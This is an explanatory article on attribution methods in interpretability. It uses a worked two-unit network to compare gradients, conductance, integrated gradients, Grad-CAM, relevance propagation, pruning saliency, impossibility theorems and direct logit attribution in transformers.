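# Attributing a neural network's decisions to its weights, layers and singular directions

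## What it means to trace a decision to part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed when the network is later used to label images or continue text. Attribution means trying to work out what produced a given output. The candidates may be parts of the network itself, namely its layers, its individual numbers, or directions in the spaces between layers. Anyone with the network's files can repeat the arithmetic exactly, but attribution is hard because "produced" has at least four reasonable meanings, and the same parts can rank in different orders depending on which meaning is used.

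### Weights, activations and the decision score

In its simplest form, a neural network alternates two steps. It multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix, often adding a constant vector called the bias, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the matrices would multiply together into a single matrix, and a deep network could do no more than a shallow one. The entries of the matrices are called weights, and the numbers each step produces are called activations. The network computes new activations for each input using the same weights. Each position in a layer's output is called a hidden unit, or neuron.

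The network's final step produces a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has one per token (a word or a fragment of a word). It helps to explain a choice using a single number, and a natural one is the logit of the chosen answer minus the logit of a rival. This difference, the decision score, is positive when the chosen answer has the higher logit. The explanation can depend on which rival is picked, because the parts of the network that separate "cat" from "dog" can differ from those that separate "cat" from "truck".

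A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two hidden units and one score. Its first-layer matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), its nonlinearity is ReLU, and its decision score is s = h₁ − h₂, so unit 1 counts for the chosen answer and unit 2 for the rival. On the input x = (2, −1):

- unit 1 computes 3 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 6
- unit 2 computes 4 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 3

Both results are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The hidden activations are h = (6, 3), the score is s = 3, and the network gives the chosen answer.

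### Why fixed weights need an account for each input

Even when we know every weight, we can't say once and for all what each one does, because its effect depends on the input. Suppose the first input changes from 2 to 1, giving x′ = (1, −1). Unit 1 now computes 3, and unit 2 computes 4 − 5 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. So h = (3, 0), and the score is still 3, but now it comes from 3 − 0 instead of 6 − 3. A small change to either of the weights 4 and 5 would not affect the output on x′, although it would on x.

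Large models also behave this way. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 ReLU units in each feed-forward layer. On average, only 911 of those units were active for a given token. A mild penalty on activity during training reduced the average to below 30, while mean accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty. In the penalised model, the fewest units were active for pieces of web addresses and stems such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to guess, and many more were active for words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde".

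Instead of ReLU, most current models use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes effective sparsity in such models, where many activations are close enough to zero to make little difference. A weight in these models can therefore be idle to varying degrees, and its effect still depends on the input even though its value is fixed.

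### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a transformer is not a plain chain of layers. It keeps a running vector for each token of the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Every layer reads from it through one matrix multiplication and adds its result back through another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what follows from that. After any layer,

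residual stream = token embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far,

where the embedding is the vector that the token starts with. A last matrix turns the final stream into logits, so the decision score also breaks into a sum with one term per part, much as 3 broke into 6 and −3. The complication is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before each part reads it. Barez and colleagues leave it out of the sum, on the ground that for a fixed input it amounts to roughly a constant factor once one has merged the rest of it into the neighbouring weights.

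An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes how strongly to attend to the positions up to that point, then adds up transformed copies of the information there, weighted by attention. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two steps can be separated. One product of the head's weight matrices, the QK (query-key) matrix, determines where the head attends, and another, the OV (output-value) matrix, determines what it copies. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

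The other main part is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, also known as the feed-forward block. It processes each position separately, multiplying by one matrix to produce a wider hidden layer, applying a nonlinearity, and multiplying by another matrix to reduce the width again. The two-unit network above is a small MLP. Cetin and colleagues note that recent models mostly use a gated version, in which two matrices multiply the same input and the output of one scales the output of the other.

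### Four questions about one score

The table lists four versions of the question "How much did each hidden unit have to do with the score of 3 on x?"

| Question | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: how far does s move if the unit's activation rises by 0.1? | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Contribution: how much of s does the unit supply? | +6 | −3 |
| Necessity: does the decision change if the unit goes to zero? | Yes, s = −3 | No, s = 6 |
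| Sufficiency: does the decision survive if only this unit stays? | Yes, s = 6 | No, s = −3 |

The score is equally sensitive to the two units, but with opposite signs, and unit 1's contribution is twice the size of unit 2's. The two contributions add up to the score, 6 − 3 = 3. This property is called completeness, which means that the contributions sum to the total change in score from a reference input (here an input of zeros, which scores 0).

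*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how sensitivity and contribution can produce opposite rankings. In its example, a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. The total is more sensitive to B, so the next dollar should go there. But if the person put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, then A contributes $105,000 to the total and B only $10,000. In a network too, how much the output would change if one part changed is different from how much that part contributed to the output.

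A weight can contribute nothing to a score even when changing it would change the score. The weight 0 in the top row of W contributes 0 × (−1) = 0 to the score on x, but raising it to 0.1 would lower the score by 0.1. The reverse also happens. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the one-unit network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect on the output, although the output is 1 higher than it was at x = 0.

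In the table, unit 1 is both necessary and sufficient and unit 2 is neither. The two tests agree because the network has only two units, so removing one is the same as keeping only the other. If a third unit duplicates unit 1, the score becomes s = h₁ + h₃ − h₂ = 9. Zeroing either duplicate leaves a score of 3 and the decision stands, so neither is necessary, even though each contributes +6. Each is still sufficient, because keeping it alone gives a score of 6. If the output also has a bias of −8, the full score drops to 1. Zeroing either duplicate then lowers it to −5, so each is necessary, but keeping only one gives 6 − 8 = −2, so neither is sufficient.

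Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same pair of cases as OR gates and AND gates. The OR case causes practical problems in transformers. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little in normal running but take over much of the main head's function when it is disabled, so an important head can look dispensable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a single-block model, the quantity that determines whether inserting a part's activation is sufficient is generally unrelated to the one that determines whether the part is necessary, and without further assumptions neither bounds the other.

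A contribution is the share of an output assigned to one part of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that credit input features, distinguishes dividing a prediction into shares from determining how the prediction would change under an intervention. It identifies confusion of the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. In the duplicated network, for example, a share of +6 did not predict the effect of removal.

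A change to a network can also affect one input differently from how it affects many inputs on average. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If an activation predicts refusal, that shows only a correlation. If changing the activation raises the refusal rate over a set of prompts, that is evidence of an average causal effect. The average doesn't establish whether the change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had complied with. Rerunning the network on that prompt with the change in place would show this, but only for that change and that prompt.

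### The value that stands in for a missing part

A unit always has some value, so removing unit 1 means choosing a replacement value. The table uses zero, which gives a score of −3 on x and a clear win for the rival. Using 3, the value unit 1 has on x′, gives 3 − 3 = 0, an exact tie. If unit 1 averaged 4 over some dataset, using that average would give a score of 1, so the decision would stand and unit 1 would not be necessary.

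Contributions also change with the reference. Against a reference of zeros, they are +6 for unit 1 and −3 for unit 2. Against x′, where h = (3, 0), unit 1 contributes 6 − 3 = +3 and unit 2 contributes −(3 − 0) = −3. These sum to 0 because x and x′ both score 3. Both sets of contributions are complete. The first explains why x scores 3 when an input of zeros would score 0, and the second explains how x and x′ come to the same score. Unit 1's contribution is therefore undefined until a reference is named. Only sensitivity needs no reference, because a small change does not require a replacement value.

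In a language model the reference is often another prompt, and the choice of prompt determines what a comparison can find. Heimersheim and Nanda see no special meaning in an activation of zero and generally prefer to copy in activations from a chosen prompt. In a study of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", copying activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt picks out the parts that deal with language. The comparison misses parts that do the same thing on both prompts, however much the model relies on them.

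In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. A replacement value deletes information about the input, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting information that is false or that clashes with everything else. To separate these two kinds of damage, they searched for the constant that hurts the model least, since any constant deletes the same information. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on finishing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero did, and 33.0% of the damage that the average value did. So for a typical part on this task, most of the damage from zeroing came from inserting the zero rather than from deleting information.

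### Which parts to credit

Researchers can also choose which kind of unit to trace a decision to. A layer is the largest component, or built-in part of an architecture. Smaller components include attention heads, neurons and the filters of an image network. The smallest unit is a single weight, such as the 5 in the corner of W. A direction is a different kind of unit, a fixed combination of many activations. In the small network, the score depends on the hidden layer only through h₁ − h₂, so the direction that matters is (1, −1), which belongs to neither hidden unit alone. A circuit is a set of parts, together with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.

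One reason to look at directions in a transformer is that, as Elhage and colleagues observe, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate is special. Neurons inside an MLP are distinct units because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. But according to Barez and colleagues, many of them respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, so attributing a decision to one neuron can be correct and still hard to interpret. Weight matrices also have their own singular directions, each of which pairs a pattern the matrix reads with a pattern it writes.

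Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how the choice of unit affects which parts a decision is traced to. They scored the parts of five language models on six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, and kept the top 10% of parts for each example. They then calculated the share of each example's set made up of parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% for single MLP neurons.

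The coarse units, heads and blocks, were more stable across examples than the neurons, but they were not very specific to the task. Disabling the heads and blocks found for one task lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those found for other tasks. The neuron sets were far more specific to their task, though they changed from one example to the next.

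A second scoring method then selected largely different heads and blocks. For the same task, 23% of the parts selected by either method were selected by both. The parts that the original method selected for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. This suggests that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of task, so a list of "important" heads means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

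### Inputs, training data and internals

Tracing a decision to part of a network is one of three kinds of attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attributing an output to the features of the input (pixels or tokens), to the examples in the training data, and to the components of the model. Separate research communities developed around the three, but their techniques overlap heavily. Researchers in all three remove features, examples or components, take gradients, or fit a simple linear model.

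The targets are easy to confuse, but the small network shows how different they can be. On x both hidden units are active, so the score is 3x₁ − (4x₁ + 5x₂) = −x₁ − 5x₂. With x = (2, −1), the first input contributes −2 and the second +5, so attribution to inputs credits x₂ with the decision. Attribution to internals credits unit 1, which does not depend on x₂, since the weight between them is 0. These results are consistent, because x₂ = −1 helps the chosen answer by lowering unit 2 from 8 to 3. The input scores alone don't show this. Barez and colleagues make the same complaint about saliency maps, the heat maps that mark influential pixels in an image. The maps can show where the evidence was without showing what the network did with it.

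Attribution to training data concerns how W came to have a 5 in its corner during training. The standard test is to leave an example out, retrain and compare the outputs, but this takes so much compute that most methods approximate it. Inspecting the finished network cannot show which data produced its weights, because two networks could reach identical weights from different data, and every attribution to inputs or internals would then be the same for both.

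## Gradients as a measure of responsibility

The gradient of the decision score is a list of slopes, one for each input, activation and weight in the network. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which is also used in training. Backpropagation starts at the score and works backward through the layers, multiplying slopes along the way. One backward pass yields every slope, whereas removing parts one at a time takes a new run of the network for each part. Many attribution methods start from gradients because they take so little computation.

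### Turning slopes into contributions

The gradient ∂s/∂y measures how sensitive s is to a hidden unit's activation y. In the small network, it is +1 for unit 1 and −1 for unit 2.

Gradient times value, y × ∂s/∂y, estimates a contribution by assuming that the slope at the current value holds all the way down to zero. It gives the right answers here, 6 and −3, but it can overshoot when the network has a bias. If a unit with activation 1.1 feeds ReLU(y − 1), the slope is 1, so the unit is credited with 1.1 even though the output is only 0.1. The estimate can also miss a contribution altogether. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section is flat at x = 2, so the estimate there is 0 instead of 1.

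Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, avoids both errors by averaging the slope over a straight path. The path runs from a reference input r to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂s/∂xᵢ over the points r + α(x − r), with α going from 0 to 1.

For the flat function, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution, 1. In the small network, suppose the reference is (1, −1) and the input is (2, −1), so only the first number changes. The slope is 3 for the first quarter of the path, where unit 2 is inactive, and 3 − 4 = −1 for the rest. The average is 0, which is correct because both inputs score 3. Gradient times change gives −1 because it uses only the slope at the end of the path.

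These scores belong to inputs, and two 2018 papers extended the idea to hidden units. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed internal influence, which is the average of ∂s/∂y along the path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, the part of the integrated gradients that flows through the unit:

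conductance of y = sum over inputs i of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of (∂s/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ).

Internal influence leaves out how far each input moves and how the unit responds to it, so it can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit computes y = −x, the output is y, and x goes from 0 to 1. The output falls from 0 to −1, which matches the conductance of −1, but internal influence is +1.

| Score | What it measures | Units 1 and 2, reference (0, 0) | Units 1 and 2, reference (1, −1) |
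|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity at x | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Gradient times value | Contribution, if the slope stays constant down to zero | +6, −3 | +6, −3 |
| Internal influence | Average sensitivity along the path | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Conductance | Contribution to the change from the reference | +6, −3 | +3, −3 |

The score of a filter or layer is the sum of its units' scores. The equivalent score for a weight w is w × ∂s/∂w, the weight times its gradient.

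### Conductance on two real networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, disabled each one separately and recorded the drop in the predicted label's score. They did the same with the other methods' top filters. The correlation between a method's scores and the measured drops was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for raw activations.

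Gradient times activation did better than any of them, at 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because disabling filters one at a time is close to measuring a gradient in one large step. Their objection to the test is fair, but it also implies that anyone who only wants to predict the effect of removing a single filter has little reason to prefer conductance.

Conductance did better at choosing groups of filters. Disabling an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's answer, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Disabling the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer for just 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish five classes using only a few filters picked for each class. With the smallest selection, accuracy averaged 69% for filters picked by conductance, 57% for gradient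 times activation and 49% for internal influence. With the largest selection, the gap between conductance and gradient times activation shrank to about three points.

The second network classified the sentiment of reviews using 256 convolution filters. The correlation with measured drops was 0.88 for conductance, 0.99 for gradient times activation and −0.43 for internal influence. Internal influence had the same sign error as in the toy case, because the word vectors were mostly negative and it leaves them out of the product. Conductance also showed that nearly every filter contributed consistently to either positive or negative sentiment, and it identified a few filters that responded to negations such as "not bad".

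The 2018 experiment stopped at 100 images because the computation was slow. Following the formula literally means tracking how every unit responds to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is unnecessary. Moving the sum over inputs inside the average gives, at each point on the path, the sum of (movement of input i) × (response of y to input i). By the chain rule, that sum is simply the rate at which y itself changes along the path. So conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along whatever curve the hidden activations trace, and a short sum approximates it:

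conductance of y ≈ sum over steps k of (∂s/∂y at step k) × (y at step k − y at step k − 1).

Standard gradient functions are enough to compute this. Shrikumar and colleagues tested the scores on a network that reads handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their reference values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Conductance had almost the same error as a single gradient multiplied by the difference from the reference: 457.9 versus 457.3 in the first convolutional layer, and 255.5 versus 255.3 in the second. The single gradient took 14 seconds and conductance took 564, though better batching would have narrowed the gap. They still advise against relying on the single gradient in general, because it fails wherever a unit saturates. Attribution patching in language models is based on the same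 product, with the reference values taken from a second prompt.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, draws a heat map of the image regions that supported a class. It works on one convolutional layer, usually the last, where each filter produces a grid of activations. For each filter, it averages the gradient of the class score over the grid and multiplies the activations by that average. It then adds the results across filters and sets negative totals to zero. The map is a form of gradient times value, with one averaged gradient per filter. Zhang and colleagues class Grad-CAM as attribution to input features, and most people use it that way, but the products for individual filters are scores for components of the network. To apply the same formula to a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, users arrange the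 patch vectors in a grid.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, distributes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units below it in proportion to what each contributed to its value. In the small network, the score of 3 first splits into 6 for unit 1 and −3 for unit 2. Unit 1 received everything from the first input, so all 6 goes there. Unit 2's value of 3 was the sum of 8 from the first input and −5 from the second, so its −3 splits into −8 and +5. The inputs end up with 6 − 8 = −2 and +5, the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree on any ReLU network without biases under this basic rule, but the variants practitioners use differ from gradient times input. Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies activations together and passes them through a softmax,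 the function that turns attention scores into proportions.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method in this family, LTP. It takes the vector that the model uses to compute the chosen token's logit and sends it backward through the network, with the activations frozen at their values from the forward pass. This gives a direction in the residual stream at every layer, and a component's score is the dot product of that direction with the component's output. Where two quantities are multiplied, as in a gated MLP, LTP splits the credit between them in a fixed ratio, equally by default. Rankings of heads and neurons were best when about 80% of the credit went to gates and attention scores, while rankings of input tokens were best with a more even split.

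Jantsch and colleagues used several methods to rank the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual sentences. They tested whether the top-ranked parts were necessary, by zeroing them, and whether they were sufficient, by keeping only them. Almost every method passed the necessity test. On sufficiency, LTP scored 123.5, where a score above 100 means that the selected parts alone gave the right token a higher probability than the whole model did. Attribution patching scored 81.4. The plain gradient passed the necessity test but scored only 27.6 on sufficiency, the same as a random order. On sentences like "Mary gave the apple to", ranking heads by activation size gave a higher overall score than LTP, 92.9 against 86.9.

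LTP's main advantage is speed. On a reading-comprehension dataset it took 129 seconds, against 5,371 for activation patching, which needs a separate run for each component. When Jantsch and colleagues compared the two methods on all 1,024 of the model's attention heads, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is noise. LTP also loses about 2.3% of the credit in each layer because of how it treats the softmax. Because it explains only one token's logit, it misses heads that act by suppressing competing tokens.

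### Scoring a single weight

A weight's gradient is the activation flowing into it times the slope of the unit it feeds. For the weight of 4 in the small network, the activation is 2 and the slope is −1, so the gradient is −2 and the weight's score, weight times gradient, is −8. If the slope stayed constant, deleting a weight would subtract exactly its score from s. The table compares that prediction with the result of rerunning the network.

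| Weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Predicted s without it | Actual s without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | −8 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | +1 | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The four scores sum to 3, so they are complete, and three of the four predictions are exact. The prediction for the weight of 4, which we call w, is wrong because of ReLU. On this input, unit 2 computes 2w − 5, which reaches zero when w falls to 2.5. At that point s is 6. Lowering w further makes the sum more negative, but ReLU keeps the unit's output at zero, so s doesn't change. Weakening unit 2 can therefore raise s by at most 3, the amount the unit was subtracting.

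Integrating along a path helps only if the path matches the question. Moving w alone from 0 to 4 and adding up the slopes gives −3, the true effect of having that weight in the network. But the true effects of the four weights are 6, 0, −3 and 5, which sum to 8 instead of the 3 that completeness requires. Scaling all four weights up from zero together restores completeness, but unit 2 then stays active along the whole path and w again scores −8. The four scores therefore cannot all predict the effects of deleting their weights and also sum to 3.

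### Why every layer gets the same total

The output weights of the small network, +1 and −1, have gradients of 6 and 3, which are the activations they multiply. Their weight-times-gradient scores are therefore 6 and −3, which sum to 3, the same total as the scores in W. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove that this equality between layers holds in general, one unit at a time, in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. Let a hidden unit in a network without biases have weighted input z and activation a = ReLU(z).

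- An incoming weight w that carries activation b has gradient b × ∂s/∂z. The products w × b add up to z, so the incoming scores sum to z × ∂s/∂z.
- An outgoing weight v that feeds a unit with weighted input z⁺ has gradient a × ∂s/∂z⁺. The products v × ∂s/∂z⁺ add up to ∂s/∂a, so the outgoing scores sum to a × ∂s/∂a.
- If the unit is active, a equals z and the two slopes are equal. If it is silent, both sums are zero. Either way, incoming and outgoing scores have the same sum.

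Unit 1 has 6 + 0 coming in and 6 going out, and unit 2 has −8 + 5 coming in and −3 going out. Summing over the units in a hidden layer shows that the weight matrices just below and above it have equal totals. The last matrix's scores sum to s, so repeating this step for each hidden layer shows that every matrix has a total of s. The same result follows more quickly from scaling, because doubling every weight in any one layer doubles the score, which makes the score equally sensitive to the scale of each layer.

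If a network has biases, a layer's weight scores add up to the same total only when one includes the bias scores of that layer and every later one. Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its spread over a batch of examples. When the software recomputes that spread for each batch, this step cancels any rescaling of the weights just before it, so those weights' scores sum to zero.

Conductance has the equal-totals property even with biases. If all information passes through a layer, the change in s over each step along the path is the sum of each unit's slope times its change, taken over all units in that layer. Adding up the steps gives s(x) − s(r), so the total is the same for every such layer.

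Complete methods of this kind therefore cannot identify which layer made the decision in a plain sequential network. If the score is 12 above the reference, the method assigns a total of 12 to each layer of a twenty-layer classifier, whether the layer detects edges or separates breeds of dog. A chart of importance by layer should be flat, and any differences between layers come from biases, approximation error or an extra step such as taking absolute values. Taking absolute values does produce a ranking, with a total of 19 for W and 9 for the output weights. But the difference comes from the −8 and +5 that partly cancel inside unit 2, so it measures how much the weights in a layer oppose each other.

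Within a layer, the scores still differ from one unit to another. In a transformer, the totals for different blocks can also differ, because the residual stream carries information around each attention block and MLP, so no single block separates the input from the output.

### Weight scores in pruning

Weight saliency comes from pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. According to Tanaka and colleagues, Skeletonization, one of the first pruning algorithms, used the training loss in place of a decision score and ranked parameters by the negative of weight times gradient. This first-order score is nearly useless after training, because training stops where the gradient of the loss is close to zero. Optimal Brain Damage, from LeCun, Denker and Solla around 1990, therefore ranks each weight by its square times the second derivative of the loss, so a weight matters if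 the loss curves sharply around it. SNIP, from 2018, returned to the first-order score, took its absolute value, and applied it before training, when the gradients are still large.

All three identify weights that can be removed with little increase in the loss over a training set, whereas attribution concerns one decision. The second derivative would not have corrected the prediction for the weight of 4 either, because s is linear in that weight down to 2.5, so its second derivative there is zero.

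Equal layer totals caused a failure in pruning. If every layer has the same total score, layers with more weights have a lower average score per weight. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network then removes the most weights from the largest layer and can delete all of them, making the network untrainable. Tanaka and colleagues observed this in VGG image classifiers pruned with SNIP, whose scores approximately follow this pattern even though they are absolute values. Their method, SynFlow, deletes weights over many rounds and recomputes the scores after each one. As a layer shrinks, its remaining weights score higher, which protects the layer from being deleted entirely.

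A follow-up study found that shuffling which weights were kept within each layer made little difference to the trained network's accuracy. Tanaka and colleagues confirmed this for convolutional networks at moderate compression, but report a larger effect in fully connected ones. In those convolutional networks, the scores were therefore useful mainly for deciding how many weights to keep in each layer, and much less for choosing which ones. The scores were computed before training, so the finding is only weak evidence about trained networks.

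### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem has two premises about the method:

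- It is complete: the scores sum to the change from the reference.
- It is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. It concerns behaviour near the input, while the reference lies further away.

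Three functions of one number show why it holds. Each is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2.
- x/2 is rising there, with slope 0.5.
- x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1.5) is falling, with slope −1.

With only one feature, completeness forces the score to be 1 in all three cases, so the score alone can't show whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature in a sum of such functions gets the same score it would get on its own. The plain gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the three cases.

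By the theorem, a positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding spurious features, which a model relies on but should not, and to recourse, telling people what to change to get a different decision. The scores are still correct as descriptions of the change from the reference, as the contribution of 1 is in all three functions. The methods may also still work on some models, but the scores alone cannot rule out failure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the three functions, one more run at x = 2.1 is enough. The proof is about input features, but the argument also applies to hidden units if one treats the layers above them as the model.

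One reply is that some newer methods fall outside the premises. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components by gradient descent and shows that the resulting scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. A component scored by itself always gets zero, so scores for separate functions don't carry over to their sum.

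Producing a ranking isn't enough to escape the theorem. Integrated gradients can be sorted into a ranking, and the theorem still applies to a guess based on that order because the guess is still based on the scores. Arora and colleagues show that after one step of plain gradient descent, their own scores are on average close to a reweighted version of integrated gradients, shifted by a constant. Their method differs in the rest of the training, which adjusts the ranking according to what happens when the model runs with lower-ranked components replaced. They consider this the more substantive reply, since Bilodeau and colleagues had called for methods that optimise the task directly. The theorem therefore no longer proves that the method fails, but this doesn't show that it succeeds, and the ranking can only be as informative as the loss chosen to train it.

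Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the order of a collinear pair is a coin flip. The duplicated unit in the previous section is an extreme case, because the network contains no difference between the two copies that would justify ranking one above the other.

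## Adding up what each part writes to the output

Direct logit attribution divides a transformer's decision score among its parts, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. It requires one forward pass and no gradients.

### Splitting the score

Let x be the final residual stream at the position where the model picks the next token. It is the sum of the token embedding e and the outputs o₁, o₂ and so on of the attention heads and MLPs. In many models, the last normalisation divides x by ρ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Let w be the chosen token's vector in the output matrix minus the rival's, with the gains multiplied in. Then, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out,

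decision score = (w · e + w · o₁ + w · o₂ + …) / ρ.

Each term is one part's contribution, and it can be split further in the same way. An MLP's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed column of weights, so every neuron gets a term. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this to divide a head's contribution by source token. For "The Colosseum is in", this would give a head separate terms for "The" and "Colosseum".

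In the small network, we can treat the hidden activations (6, 3) as the final stream, with w = (1, −1). The terms are 6 and −3, as before. A final normalisation divides them by ρ = √((36 + 9)/2) ≈ 4.74, so the contributions become 1.26 and −0.63 and the score becomes 0.63.

### What a fixed normalisation hides

These contributions add up because they all use the value of ρ from the run being explained. But ρ depends on every part. Subtracting unit 1's contribution gives a score of −0.63, whereas actually removing unit 1 would lower ρ to 2.12 and give a score of −1.41.

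Holding ρ fixed can also give credit to a part that has no effect on the score. Suppose another part adds (6, 3) to the stream, doubling it. ρ doubles too, so the score stays at 0.63, but the new part still gets half the credit. *READ* (2026), a method for video models, addresses this by ignoring the component of w that points along the stream, which made up 32–44% of w. A single correction at the end of the network is still too crude, because a typical block moves the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block moves it by 97%. *READ* therefore averages the gradient over each block's step, much as integrated gradients averages over a path.

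Contributions can add up to the right total even when the credit is divided wrongly among the parts. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions summed to within 0.04 of a decision score of 4.31, but the sum would have been just as close if half the credit had gone to a part that only rescaled the stream.

The split also applies only to logits. Probabilities come from a softmax over all the logits, so a part's contribution to a logit doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. *IG-Lens* (2026) gets layer contributions that sum to the change in probability by including the softmax in the path of integration.

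### The logit lens and vocabulary space

Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. This gives a running total of the contributions that direct logit attribution separates. With ρ held fixed, the change in the lens's logits from one layer to the next is the later layer's contribution.

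*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) applied the same projection to the weights, without running the model on any input. Multiplying a neuron's output column by the embedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores. The projection turns a head's QK matrix into a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token, and its OV matrix into a table of which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the sentiment of film reviews and projected the changes in the weights, they got words that express opinions about films. Other researchers have since projected the singular vectors of weight matrices in the same way.

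A projected weight shows what a part tends to write, but the part's contribution to a decision also depends on how strongly it was active. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that activation accounted for 52% of the variance in contributions in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. A component's output column alone narrowed the tokens it would support only to about the top seventh of the vocabulary.

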